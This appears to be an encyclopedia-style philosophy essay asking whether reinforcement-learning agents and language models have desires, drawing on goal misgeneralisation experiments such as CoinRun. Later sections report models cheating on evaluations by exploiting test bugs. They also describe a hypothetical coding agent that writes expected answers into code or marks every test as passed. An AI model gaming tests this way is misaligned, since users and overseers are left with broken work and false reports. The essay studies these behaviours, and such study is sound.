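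This is the most convincing answer in the case of people, but it leaves the feedback theorist with a lot to explain. Success semantics gets the contents of beliefs from desires, so it can't simply assume beliefs about rooms and sensors. It also isn't obvious which cause a belief is about. The warm air causes the reading, but so do the radiator and the power station. Several sources of information help, because the causal routes to both thermometers and to the shivering people first divide at the air in the room. In the case of the cherries, the routes through taste and nourishment lead back to the thing in Leila's hand. But they would lead back to an imitation just as well, so she needs a further belief about what makes something a cherry.

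### Clubs and corporations

Another proposal adds desires instead of information. In *Desire homuncularism*, a 2025 talk at the University of Hong Kong, Niagara University philosopher Steve Petersen argues that complex desires which refer to the world must consist of simpler desires. He builds on a late change of mind by Dennett, who suggested in 2017 that genuine minds need parts with their own simpler forms of caring and agency.

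Petersen compares a stereotypical corporation with a volunteer club. If the corporation replaces an employee, its goal is still profit. When the club gains or loses members, its goals shift, because they come from the *Pareto frontier* of what the members want, which is the set of options where no member could do better without another doing worse. Many states of the world could produce a profit, and someone could fake one by changing the numbers in a spreadsheet. Spoofing the club would require spoofing the various motives of every member.

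Suppose Leila belongs to a four-member club that looks after a cherry tree. She goes for the fruit, and the others go for the blossom, the birds and the shade respectively. A plastic tree hung with cherry-flavoured sweets might satisfy Leila and the man who likes the shade, but the birdwatcher would complain. Two outcomes count as the same for the club only if they count as the same for every member, so adding a member can separate outcomes but never merge them. If a fake tree has a 1 in 2 chance of deceiving each member, it has a 1 in 16 chance of deceiving all four when their judgements are independent, but still a 1 in 2 chance when they all rely on the same newsletter.

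But a corporation could also send four auditors to look at the tree. It would then have several channels but still only one desire, which suggests that extra checks, rather than extra desires, make a system harder to spoof. Petersen could reply that the auditors' findings all go into a single profit figure, and that whoever controls the figure can ignore the auditors. The club has no such figure, which is a good reason to expect a system with distributed desires to be harder to spoof.

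It is a weaker reason to think that its desires refer to the world. A club's members are people whose desires are already about trees and birds, so the club's goals can inherit that content. The parts at the bottom of Petersen's hierarchy have no such desires to pass on. If four simple parts each want only a signal, the whole may want only those four signals.

For the bottom level, Petersen relies on Terrence Deacon's work. In the simplest case, two physical processes that use up energy interfere with each other in a way that makes both last longer. These processes have their own continuation at stake, and a signal can't replace that, because a false sign of more energy won't keep them going. But people also want things that do nothing for their own continuation, such as a tree on a grave. Petersen would have to show how such desires arise from the simpler ones.

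He applies the view to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its model of the game is complex, but he thinks its goal is as thin as an ordinary thermostat's. In *Teleology, agential risks, and AI well-being*, a funding proposal on the website Manifund, he says that if Deacon is right, caring needs to be built from the bottom up. The main risk he mentions is that the framework may not lead to tests that developers can use.

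### A brain in a vat

Suppose surgeons remove Leila's brain one night, keep it alive in a vat and connect it to a computer. Whenever her brain sends a command to her muscles, the computer returns exactly the signals her body would have sent. In the morning she seems to walk to the stall, buy some cherries and eat them. Her desire ends, and the next day she seems to go back.

A real cherry and the part of the program that replaces it belong to the same group because they produce the same signals. Dennett says that a rich enough system will, in effect, notice if someone changes its environment. But the surgeons have left her no difference to notice, so hers is the kind of case his "never in principle" allows for.

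If Leila wanted only the taste, and her brain can still produce the experience, she gets what she wanted. Her desires for outer things are a harder case. Defenders of sensory inclinations hold that her simplest representations of the world, such as that something small and round is in front of her, would now be correct or incorrect because of features of the program. This is because those features now determine whether her actions will bring her the experiences she wants. If her other desires depend on these representations, they may also come to be about the program. Similarly, the state of Dennett's thermostat is about whichever boiler it is connected to.

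On a historical theory, Leila still wants cherries on her first morning in the vat and doesn't get any. That seems right, and it is probably what she would say if someone told her about the operation. The answer is less clear if her brain has been in the vat from the start. Every "cherry" it learned to look for was part of the program, so it is hard to see how its learned desires could be for the fruit.

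Leila has been in the vat for thirty years, and it has seemed to her that she planted a cherry tree and picked from it every summer. A historical theory that gives most weight to recent learning may imply that she now gets exactly what she wants each summer, but she might disagree if someone told her where the cherries came from.

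## What a reinforcement-learning agent could be said to want

Unlike Leila, who spent years among real cherries before her brain went into the vat, a program that learns to play a video game only ever learns to look for things that are part of another program. Such programs make good test cases for feedback accounts because their engineers decide what counts as a reward, can record everything that happens in training, and can move things around in the game after training to see what the program does.

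### The training loop

Reinforcement learning trains a *policy*, a rule that turns what a system observes into what it does. The policy is now usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training repeats a simple loop:

1. The system observes its environment and acts.
2. The environment changes and produces a reward, a number that can be positive, negative or zero.
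3. The training algorithm adjusts the weights so that, in similar situations, the system becomes more likely to do whatever led to more reward.

The reward often comes long after the actions that led to it. DQN is a 2015 system that learned to play Atari games. Its reward was the change in the score, but moving into a good position may not change the score. DQN learned to make such moves through prediction errors like the one that lowered Leila's estimate for the cherry stall.

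*Supervised learning* works differently. AlexNet, a 2012 network, sorts images into 1,000 categories. In training, it assigned a probability to each label for an image, and the training algorithm then adjusted its weights to make the correct label more likely. AlexNet's outputs did not affect which image it received next.

### Which systems are agents?

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that DQN is an agent and AlexNet isn't. He starts from Dretske's idea that behaviour is action when learning has given an internal state control over it because of what the state indicates. Both DQN and AlexNet meet this condition. In AlexNet, some pattern of activity correlates with pictures of pandas, and training connects that pattern to the label "panda" because of the correlation. But Butlin thinks that in classifying images AlexNet performs a function without pursuing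 a goal, much as a heart does in pumping blood.

He therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to *instrumental value*. The system has to learn from how its outputs affect its later inputs, and the learning has to promote some kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole episode of interaction. DQN's training does this by passing credit back to earlier moves, but AlexNet's can't, because its outputs don't affect its later inputs.

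Butlin says that a system that learns which of several slot machines pays best is not generally an agent, because its choices don't change the situation it faces next. This condition may be too strict, because a gambler who spends the evening at the same machines does want to win. Butlin could reply that the gambler is an agent because of how he learned to do other things, such as finding the casino.

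Some reinforcement learners also plan. They learn a model that predicts what each action leads to and how much reward to expect, and use it to compare possible sequences of actions. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that such systems can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. This is supported by a planner's ability to respond as soon as an outcome's value changes. If its model stops predicting a reward for sugar water, its next plan will leave out the sugar water. Similarly, the rats that had tasted sugar water after an illness worked less for it even before they had received any more by pressing the lever.

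### From agency to wanting

An agent in Butlin's sense might still not want anything. In *Machine wanting* (2013), Daniel McShea argues that pure logic can never produce a want, so a machine that ran on pure logic would never want anything. He summarises his views on Duke University's *Teleology* page, which gives the example of a purely logical being that sees a bear charging at it and works out that the bear will eat it, but doesn't care.

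DQN isn't obviously a machine of this kind, because engineers chose the reward and training made DQN pursue points without it having to deduce that they were worth having. McShea's own account of wanting is more of a challenge. He holds that a goal-directed thing moves within a larger field that directs it, as the sound coming from a ship directs a homing torpedo. He suggests that a human want is some kind of field in the brain that directs thoughts and movements from above. He allows that a computer might simulate such a field, though he suspects that physical fields work better.

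In reinforcement learning, the nearest thing to a field may be the influence of expected reward on the weights. But this influence directs training and is absent when the finished system plays. McShea's account also doesn't determine what a system wants, since a decoy that made the same noise as the ship would direct the torpedo just as well.

Tan, in *Can machines have desires?*, is more optimistic and starts from Schroeder's theory, on which desires are what drives reward-based learning. Many reinforcement learners have an "actor", which chooses what to do, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward is still to come and so helps to train the actor. Tan argues that such systems can treat things as rewards in Schroeder's sense, and can therefore have desires even if they feel nothing. As further evidence that reward doesn't require pleasure, Tan cites an experiment in which hospitalised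 heroin addicts pressed a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes for a dose of morphine that they didn't enjoy, but wouldn't do so for salt water. But to find out *what* an actor-critic system desires, we still have to know what its parts represent.

### Three candidates

Researchers in reinforcement learning use the word "goal" in two ways, as *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out. It can mean getting as much reward as possible or a concrete achievement, such as grasping a spoon. According to the "reward hypothesis", the first covers everything we mean by goals. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) examines when this holds, both for goals that are the agent's own desires and for goals that belong to its designer. So there are at least three candidates for what a trained agent wants:

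- the reward signal;
- the outcomes that produced reward in training;
- whatever its designers intended it to achieve.

In *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021) treat an agent's estimates of future reward as representations of its goals, and hold that the reward function determines what these estimates are about. A monkey may do a task for a piece of grapefruit, but the reward is something like the pleasure of getting it, and the same sugar would not reward a cat. They argue that it therefore makes no sense to ask whether the reward signal is about grapefruit or glucose. On their view, the agent's model represents future states of a "synthetic environment", which the algorithm's specification defines, rather than states of the physical world.

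This describes the mathematics well but leaves out what the agent's goals are about, which matters for desire. Suppose two robots run the same algorithm and receive the same numerical rewards, one for picking up leaves and the other for folding towels. They seem to have different goals. Rusanen and colleagues accept that a robot often succeeds only if its synthetic environment corresponds well enough to the real one, so we can reasonably ask which real things its goals correspond to.

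Many agents also can't observe their reward. If a network's only input is the picture on a screen, the reward changes its weights much as a surgeon might change a brain, and the trained network can't look for something it can't detect. An agent that does observe its reward might learn to pursue the signal itself. Engineers normally keep the reward function out of the agent's control because, as Rusanen and colleagues note, an agent that could alter it might count anything that happened as maximally rewarding. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that such tampering can be a case of learning the wrong goal. If so, reinforcement learning can produce an agent that wants the reward signal, but we can't assume that it always does.

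Using the designers' intentions to decide what an agent wants raises a different problem, because designers with different intentions can produce identical agents. Suppose two laboratories train agents on the same game levels, in which a coin always lies at the far end. One wants an agent that collects coins, while the other wants an agent that reaches the end and uses the coin only as a marker. If they also use the same random numbers, their networks will be identical. The laboratories may disagree about what would count as a failure, but it would be strange if the agents wanted different things.

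That leaves the outcomes that produced reward in training. Both agents got the coin and the end of the level together every time, just as Leila gets sugar and a certain taste together when she eats a cherry. An experimenter can easily separate the coin from the end of the level.

### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play a game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the episode. For the test, the researchers put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dealt competently with the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

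This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what the reward was for. To find out what the agent was pursuing, the researchers gave the level an end wall that it could pass through. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, so it seems to have been trying to go right, not to reach the wall.

The critic's estimates suggest a different answer. The researchers compared its reward estimates for 950 images and found that they were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, while whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The estimates were highest just before the agent went through the wall. This is a problem for Tan's argument, because if the system has a desire, the critic's estimates suggest that the desire is for the wall, but the actor runs straight past the wall.

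Each feedback account looks at different facts about the agent.

| Account | What it asks | What the agent wants |
|---|---|---|
| Russell | What ends the behaviour? | The coin, but only because the game stops there |
| Whyte and Dretske | What would strengthen the behaviour in further training? | The coin, or anything else worth 10 |
| Control theory | What do the agent's corrections achieve? | To go as far right as possible |
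| Selection through learning | Which effect explains why training kept these connections? | The coin, although going right is a more immediate effect |
| Buckner's theory, extended to desires | Where would further corrections lead? | The coin, if it moves around in further training |

The accounts on which the agent wants the coin have the same problem that Whyte's conditions had when they implied that Leila wanted chalk. The coin would strengthen the agent's behaviour, but it doesn't explain where the agent goes. The control account explains this, and it also implies that the agent gets what it wants at the end of the level, so only the designers have a reason to be disappointed. That seems right, unless there is some other reason to think the agent wanted the coin.

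In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. Excluding trials in which the red line was in the way, the agent went for the gem 89 per cent of the time (*n* = 102). Its rewards had always come from something that was both yellow and a line, so they can't explain why it preferred the colour to the shape. Presumably the network or the training algorithm made the colour easier to learn. This is a serious problem for any account on which reinforcement alone fixes content, because the agent had a fairly definite preference that its rewards didn't determine.

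A third agent got rewards only for opening chests, and needed a key for each. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. If it had wanted keys only as a means to open chests, it should have ignored the spare ones. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it had.

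Langosco and colleagues also propose a way to measure whether an agent has a goal at all. They compare how probable its path τ would be if it were pursuing some reward function *R* with how probable the path would be if it were following a rule without a goal. The first probability is an average over possible goals,

*p*(τ) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*),

where η(*R*) is how likely each goal seemed beforehand. In a small grid, a policy that went to where its target used to be had a negative log probability of 14.1 if it had a goal and 30 if it had none. The difference of 15.9 makes its path about eight million times more probable on the assumption that it had a goal. The same method can rank the possible goals, but only those the researcher has listed. In this case the list consisted of single squares of the grid. If a policy had been after something else, such as staying close to a wall, the method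 couldn't have shown it.

### More varied training

Training on more varied levels made Langosco and colleagues' agent much less likely to run past the coin, even when only 2 per cent of the levels had the coin in a random place. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a new test of an agent trained with the coin always at the end. This agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent's score may not show that it wanted the coin, since the small difference may only mean that it was better at staying alive. It also kept moving to the right after it passed the coin. Another agent, which went on learning in the new levels without any information about rewards, learned to seek the coin. So an agent can sometimes come to pursue the intended goal without further reinforcement, if its learning method favours the right interpretation of what it has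 already seen.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain mathematically why a few informative levels may not be enough. They imagine a mouse that should find cheese in a maze, where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. Suppose the total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1, and the cheese is elsewhere in 1 per cent of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average, so if training stops once the mouse is within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may stop with this mouse. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90 per cent of levels after training, and the mouse loses more than 0.5 in each of those levels by going to the corner, it loses more than 0.45 on average. This proves only that training *can* go wrong in this way, so it is consistent with the success of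 the 2 per cent in CoinRun.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy is to keep training the agent on the levels where it falls furthest short of what it could have achieved. If the mouse ignores the cheese, it will get more and more mazes where the cheese is somewhere else. They prove that an ideal version of this method prevents goal misgeneralisation across all the levels available for training. In their experiments, existing versions did better than standard training but sometimes still failed.

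The proof assumes that the reward is reliable in those unusual levels. This assumption is reasonable for cheese in a maze, but for Leila it would mean that something rewarded her for real cherries and not for imitations.

### When the weights stop changing

Engineers often train a system until it is good enough and then freeze its weights, which ends reinforcement. By Whyte's second condition, a frozen agent has no desires, because neither getting the coin nor missing it changes how likely the agent is to act the same way in future. But an agent that runs to the right on its last day of training and does the same the next day doesn't seem to have stopped wanting anything. Leila would likewise still want cherries if an injury left her unable to form new habits.

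Whyte could ask what *would* reinforce the behaviour if training resumed, but that depends on the engineers, who could reward the same frozen network for getting coins, touching walls or standing still. Nothing in the network makes one of these the right choice. Buckner's theory has a similar problem if extended to desires, because different rewards would lead the corrections in different directions.

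Butlin holds that reinforcement learners are still agents after their weights are frozen, because their behaviour results from the right kind of learning. He also considers a network trained by supervised learning to copy a reinforcement learner's every move. He denies that the copy is an agent, because its training did not depend on the consequences of its actions. Once the original's weights are frozen, the two networks may behave identically and differ only in their histories, like Davidson and Swampman. Butlin accepts the parallel and thinks that Swampman would not be an agent at first either. But treating only one of the networks as having a goal does not help anyone predict what the two will do next, or how they will respond if their environment changes.

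Feedback within an episode can continue after training. An agent with frozen weights still sees obstacles and corrects its course, so the control account still applies. Some such agents also observe their rewards and could change their behaviour in response. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it followed an expert that knew the order. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent could observe that its rewards were negative, but it kept following the partner and accumulating negative rewards.

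This is evidence against the view that the agent wanted the reward signal. The agent could observe the signal throughout, but only the partner's movements affected its course, so following the partner is a better candidate for what it wanted. Shah and colleagues, however, count behaviour as consistent with a goal if we can view it as performing some task well, whether or not the system has a "desire" or even represents the goal.

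They also studied an agent that never stopped learning. It got a reward for each tree it chopped down, and trees grew back faster when more were standing. At first it was so bad at chopping that any improvement earned it more reward. Its behaviour then fitted both a goal of chopping sustainably and a goal of chopping as fast as possible. As its skill grew, it cut down nearly everything, got almost no reward for a long time and eventually learned to leave some trees standing. In other runs, trees could not grow back once they were all gone, and the agent never recovered.

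Just before the agent fells the last tree for the first time, it could have the same weights and the same past in both of these worlds. In one, further corrections will lead it to chop sustainably, while in the other it will have nothing left to learn from. An extension of Buckner's theory would therefore give the two agents different desires. Buckner does make content relative to an environment, but it is hard to believe that what an agent wants now depends on whether trees will grow back after it has chopped them all down.

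### Playing for the score

An agent that misgeneralises scores badly on the reward it trained with. In *reward hacking*, by contrast, the agent gets a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) gives a formal condition from earlier work, under which a proxy reward is "hackable" if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Reward hacking suggests that agents want reward as such, whereas the coin example suggested that they don't.

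METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, found a great deal of such behaviour in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR says a model cheats when it exploits bugs in the test or uses strategies that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR was trying to estimate the model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate depends heavily on how one scores the cheating.

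| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Counting the cheating as failure measures the model against what the task designers intended, while counting it as success measures the model against the score. Leaving those attempts out avoids the choice but discards all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is partly why the interval is so wide. We have to decide what counts as success before we can calculate the time horizon, so we can't use it to find out what the model was trying to do.

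The cheating alone doesn't show that the model wanted a high score. The model may have been doing what had earned rewards in training, much as the CoinRun agent kept running to the right. Or it may have wanted the score, or wanted reward and mistaken the evaluation for training, since evaluations normally leave a model's weights unchanged and so provide no reinforcement. Reaching the score by a route that training had never rewarded would be stronger evidence that the model wanted it, just as Leila shows that she wants cherries by reaching across the table when someone moves them. But outsiders rarely know what training rewarded. METR also thinks that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, which makes it harder to attribute the cheating to a fixed goal.

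One could tell the model that nobody will look at the score. If it wanted the score only because someone would see it, it should stop cheating, but it might continue if the cheating is a habit from training. The test works only if the model understands and believes what it is told.

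## Whether language models and agents built on them have desires with content

Language models such as ChatGPT seem to understand much of what people tell them. They also readily type sentences such as "I want to help you", but they learned these sentences from people who had desires, so the sentences alone don't show that the models have any.

### Feedback from texts, ratings and tools

A language model is a neural network that reads a piece of text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. It writes by picking a likely word, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

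Most of a language model's training consists of predicting existing text. Suppose the text is "Leila went to the stall and bought some cherries", and the model has read as far as "some". If it gives "cherries" a probability of 0.2, the usual measure of its error is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to raise that probability. At 0.25, the error would be about 1.39.

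Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training is enough like natural selection for the purposes of teleosemantics, because it keeps the weights that reduce the error. They don't think it matters that changes to the weights, unlike mutations, aren't random. Training also provides the error correction that Buckner's theory requires. But prediction has no effect on the world. The sentence about Leila ends the same way whatever the model predicts, so its predictions, like AlexNet's labels, don't change what it faces next, end a search or get it anything.

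A model may still have to represent the world to predict text about it, as some knowledge of physics helps in predicting a physics textbook. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers could read the state of each square from the model's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7 per cent, and when they altered that activity, the moves it predicted changed accordingly. This is good evidence that the model had something like beliefs about the board, but not that it wanted to win.

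After this, companies usually train the model on the quality of its responses. People or other AI systems rate the responses, or a program checks whether the model's code passes some tests, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. This is reinforcement in roughly Whyte's sense. Even when a whole answer gets one rating, the answer is a sequence in which earlier choices affect later ones, because every word the model writes becomes part of what it reads next. This distinguishes the training from the slot machines that Butlin excluded, though the two may look alike. Ratings lack anything like satiation, since a high rating doesn't make the next one less effective. This is a problem under Whyte's first condition but not under Dretske's formula.

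Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask what could connect a model's states to things outside language. A link to sensory representations wouldn't be enough, because we would then have to explain what those were about. They suggest that if raters check whether answers are true, training on their ratings may give the model a function that involves the world and not just words. But raters give the same rating to a true answer and one that only looks true to them, so this feedback can't distinguish the two, just as taste can't distinguish cherries from good imitations.

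Grindrod (2024) raises a different doubt in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*. Models produced impressive text before anyone rated their answers, so it would be odd if rating answers, a relatively marginal procedure, made the difference between having content and lacking it. This objection seems weak for desire. Connecting Dennett's thermostat to a boiler takes little work compared with building the thermostat, but it determines what the thermostat regulates.

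A model also gets the results of its actions while people are using it. For example, a test fails, a search finds nothing, or the user writes "no, the other file". The model's weights normally no longer change at this stage, but the result becomes part of the text the model reads and so affects what it does next. This is the kind of error reduction that control theorists describe. A result can also end the behaviour, as when an agent stops because the tests pass.

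These results can even reinforce behaviour for a while. If a command reveals why one test failed, the model may be more likely to use it on the next failure in the same session, which researchers call in-context learning. The lesson disappears when the session ends unless the agent keeps notes. A file with the line "run that command first" could meet Whyte's second condition from one day to the next without any change to the weights.

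### The agent that reruns its tests

Suppose a shop asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, to repair a function that calculates discounts. Two of the function's ten tests fail. The agent edits the function, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again until all ten pass, then reports that it has finished. Did it want working code, passing tests, or neither?

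If the repair is sound, the function started working when the last test passed, so the point at which the agent stopped fits both a desire for working code and a desire for passing tests. The agent's training may not decide between them either. Suppose training rewarded passing tests. Models usually passed by making the code work, so working code was the more immediate effect, and Papineau's rule favours it. But some models may have passed by writing the expected answers directly into the code. Training would have strengthened this just as much, and the only relevant effect it shares with a sound repair is that the tests passed.

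The control theorist's method is more useful here. An experimenter can separate the two outcomes and see which one the agent's corrections serve.

| What the experimenter does | If the agent wants working code | If it wants passing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Makes one test expect the wrong price, and locks the tests | It leaves that test failing | It makes the function give the wrong price |
| Lets all the tests pass, but shows a wrong price for an order they don't cover | It goes back to work | It stops |
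| Provides a command that marks every test as passed | It ignores the command | It uses the command |

If an agent always behaved as in the middle column, there would be good reason to say it wants working code. METR's findings about cheating suggest that some models would often behave as in the last column. Even then, passing tests may not be what the agent wanted most. Someone who goes out for cherries and comes home with plums may have wanted cherries and settled for plums. Similarly, an agent that writes in the expected answers only after twenty failed repairs may have wanted working code and settled for passing the tests.

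There is also a case for "neither". The agent may write in the answers if the user says that only the test results matter, but not if the user says that customers will pay these prices tomorrow. If so, it treats both outcomes as means to doing what the user asked, much as Leila would have bought plums if all she wanted was a treat. Or it may have no further aim. If it kept running the tests after the user cancelled the job, it might just be repeating a pattern from training, like the agent that ran past the coin.

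Researchers could also look inside the model, as they did with a model trained on Othello games. They would search for one state that tracks whether the code works and another that tracks whether the tests pass, then alter each to see which one controls when the agent stops. But the two states will be hard to tell apart if working code and passing tests nearly always went together in training.

### Going by what they do

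Coding agents provide some of the best evidence that systems built on language models have desires. They divide a large task into smaller ones, often write out a plan, and revise it when something fails. Goldstein and Levinstein think it natural to describe such an agent as having beliefs about the code and a desire to satisfy the user's specification. If that description predicts the agent's behaviour well, Dennett would count the desire as real. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world, but leave open whether they have beliefs and desires in the full sense.

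One reason for their doubt is that the agent's goals come from the user. This seems like a weak reason. If Leila's doctor tells her to eat cherries and she works hard to find some, she wants cherries. They also point out that an agent typically starts each session without memory of earlier ones. But a desire can last just an afternoon, and a person who can't form new memories can still want lunch.

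They take instability more seriously. A small change in a prompt can make a model behave quite differently, which makes it hard to see its outputs as means to a single goal. They offer two replies. One is that each session produces a new agent, so the agent that wants to beat you at chess today isn't the one that wrote you a poem yesterday. The weights would then resemble a genome shared by many short-lived animals. This fits the facts about feedback fairly well, since correction happens within a session, while lasting reinforcement happens between successive versions of the model.

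The other reply is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind the different outputs. A model that contradicts itself might then be saying things it doesn't believe. This reply is harder to test, because almost any output would please somebody. To support it, one would have to use the supposed goal to predict what a model will do in an unusual case, such as when the user has asked for criticism but clearly hopes for praise.

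Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, are more confident about *language agents*, which combine a language model with stored records of the agent's observations, desires and plans. Their main examples are the inhabitants of Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each agent starts with a written description of its job, relationships and goals, and the language model uses this description and the agent's memories to plan each day. One agent, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, met every resident of the town, invited them and asked what activities they would like. Little besides that goal connects all these conversations. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that nearly all the theories they consider imply that such agents have beliefs and desires. The exceptions are theories that tie these states to conscious experience.

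Robert Stalnaker's theory is very close to Whyte's desire principle, so it leaves room for a perverse interpreter, who might say that the agent wanted a birthday party and had mistaken beliefs about the date. The agent's written goal mentions Valentine's Day, which seems to rule this out, but the words have that meaning because of how people use English.

On Grindrod's view, a model's output can be meaningful even if the model has no mental states with content, because its words belong to a language that already exists. English might then supply the content of the Smallville agent's goal, while the way the program makes the agent act on the sentence would make that goal a desire. But the sentence affects the agent only through what the language model does with it. If the model consistently treated "Valentine's Day" as we treat "Halloween", we would hardly say that the agent wanted a Valentine's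 Day party just because that is what the sentence means in English. Grindrod's view is also a reason for caution about what chatbots tell us, since "I want the code to work" can be meaningful even if the chatbot that typed it wants nothing.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, prefer to start from simple observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France. From these and assumptions about how mental states depend on one another, they argue that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. They reject the objection that a language model "just" predicts words, comparing it to a van Gogh painting, which is made of pigment and oil but is not just pigment and oil. They also deny that bizarre mistakes show that a model has no mind, since children make plenty of them.

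These are good replies to some common arguments, but they don't help much with the content of desires, because an observer can agree that the coding agent is trying to get something right without knowing whether that something is the code or the test results.

### Does anything have to matter?

So far, this section has treated desire as something to look for in a system whose states may already have content. Rosa Cao of Stanford University suggested the opposite order in *Does anything matter to an LLM?*, a talk at AIH Lab's 2024 workshop in Hong Kong, *The Linguistic and Cognitive Capacities of LLMs*. According to the abstract, a naturalistic theory of meaning needs agents that can succeed or fail, so a model can mean something by its words only if it cares about the consequences.

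Success semantics has a similar implication, because it derives the contents of beliefs from desires. If the Othello model has no desires, its internal representation of the board doesn't count as beliefs, however accurate it is. A teleosemanticist could answer that training already provides a standard of success. But for a model that has only learned to predict text, that standard is whether it predicted the right word, and it's hard to see why this would matter to the model.

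Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, argues that nothing can matter to a program running on an ordinary digital computer. Like Petersen, Kiefer traces desire to processes that keep themselves going. On this account, small random fluctuations help drive what a living thing does, while its structure and what it has learned constrain them, so its thinking is inseparable from its physics. A digital computer has to suppress such fluctuations so that every switch is clearly on or off, and the same program could run on quite different hardware. Kiefer compares this to a sign made of flaming letters, which would carry the same message if something else that glows replaced the fire. Such a system can store knowledge, but Kiefer thinks a desire has to help start action from within.

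Kiefer sees reward hacking as a symptom of this lack. People chase short-term rewards too, but they can have grounds for stopping, whereas a sufficiently capable reinforcement learner would have no grounds for leaving its reward alone. The behaviour of existing systems doesn't fit this account well. Neither the agent that ran past the coin nor the one that kept following the wrong partner was pursuing its reward, though Kiefer could say that they weren't capable enough.

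The emphasis on hardware also has the odd consequence that the source of a model's random numbers could matter to whether it has desires. Computers usually run a program to generate the random numbers that help a model pick its next word. Kiefer accepts that taking them from physical noise instead would be a step towards the right kind of system, though only a first one. But the coding agent would behave much as before, and nothing about this change seems to bring it closer to wanting anything. If living physics does explain why some things care, the account must still explain what they care about. Kiefer's simplest illustration of life doesn't help with this, because it is a fire, which has no preference about what it burns.

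### Consistent goals and consistent answers

Nicholas Shea argues in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* that dealing with conflicts between desires is part of what it takes to be an agent. For example, someone who wants both food and the respect of friends may hold back at a buffet. If they put food first at one moment and respect at the next, each action would undo what the previous one achieved.

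Dennett's view guarantees some coherence, because we attribute goals only to behaviour that makes sense as the pursuit of them. There is no such guarantee if goals are real representations inside the system. The coding agent might represent both working code and passing tests as goals, with nothing to settle which prevails. Shea therefore holds that agency also involves mechanisms that make a system weigh its goals against one another in a fairly stable way. This stability is a matter of degree, and people are often quite incoherent. A coding agent's written plan may be a modest mechanism of this kind, since it keeps later steps in line with earlier ones, but it may not determine how much correctness to give up for speed.

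Experiments on preferences can show how coherent a model's choices are, but not why they are coherent. Researchers usually describe two outcomes, ask the model which it prefers, and repeat this for many pairs. They then try to assign each outcome a number, called its *utility*, so that the model tends to choose the outcome with the higher number. According to *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Mazeika and colleagues found in 2025 that such preferences become stronger and more coherent as models become more capable.

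*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) applied this method to seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, and to four kinds of outcome, concerning religion, animals, countries and policy. This produced 28 sets of utilities. The researchers tested each set on choices they had not used to calculate it. On average, the utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of these choices correctly, with a range of 88.9 to 100 per cent, whereas guessing would be right about half the time.

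But a biographer who knew Leila well could answer hundreds of such questions on her behalf, as consistently as she could, without sharing any of her preferences. A model that has read a lot of what people say about animals and countries may likewise answer consistently without sharing their preferences.

One test for desire is whether a model tries to bring about the outcomes it says it prefers. *AI Revealed Preferences* describes an attempt of this kind by Zhou and Ackerman, who found that offering these outcomes as incentives had no reliable effect on how well models performed their tasks. By Dretske's formula this is evidence against a desire, because an outcome that a model wanted should strengthen whatever leads to it. But the models may already have been doing their best, or they may have doubted that anyone would deliver the prize.

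Other studies look at *revealed* preferences, which are shown by what a model actually chooses. In a 2025 study by Gu, Wang and Han, the "revealed" choices were made in hypothetical cases with more context, so the models had little reason to think they were really choosing anything. *AI Revealed Preferences* makes this criticism and instead compares models' preferences between real-world tasks. It also cites a 2026 study of revealed preferences that found only moderate coherence.

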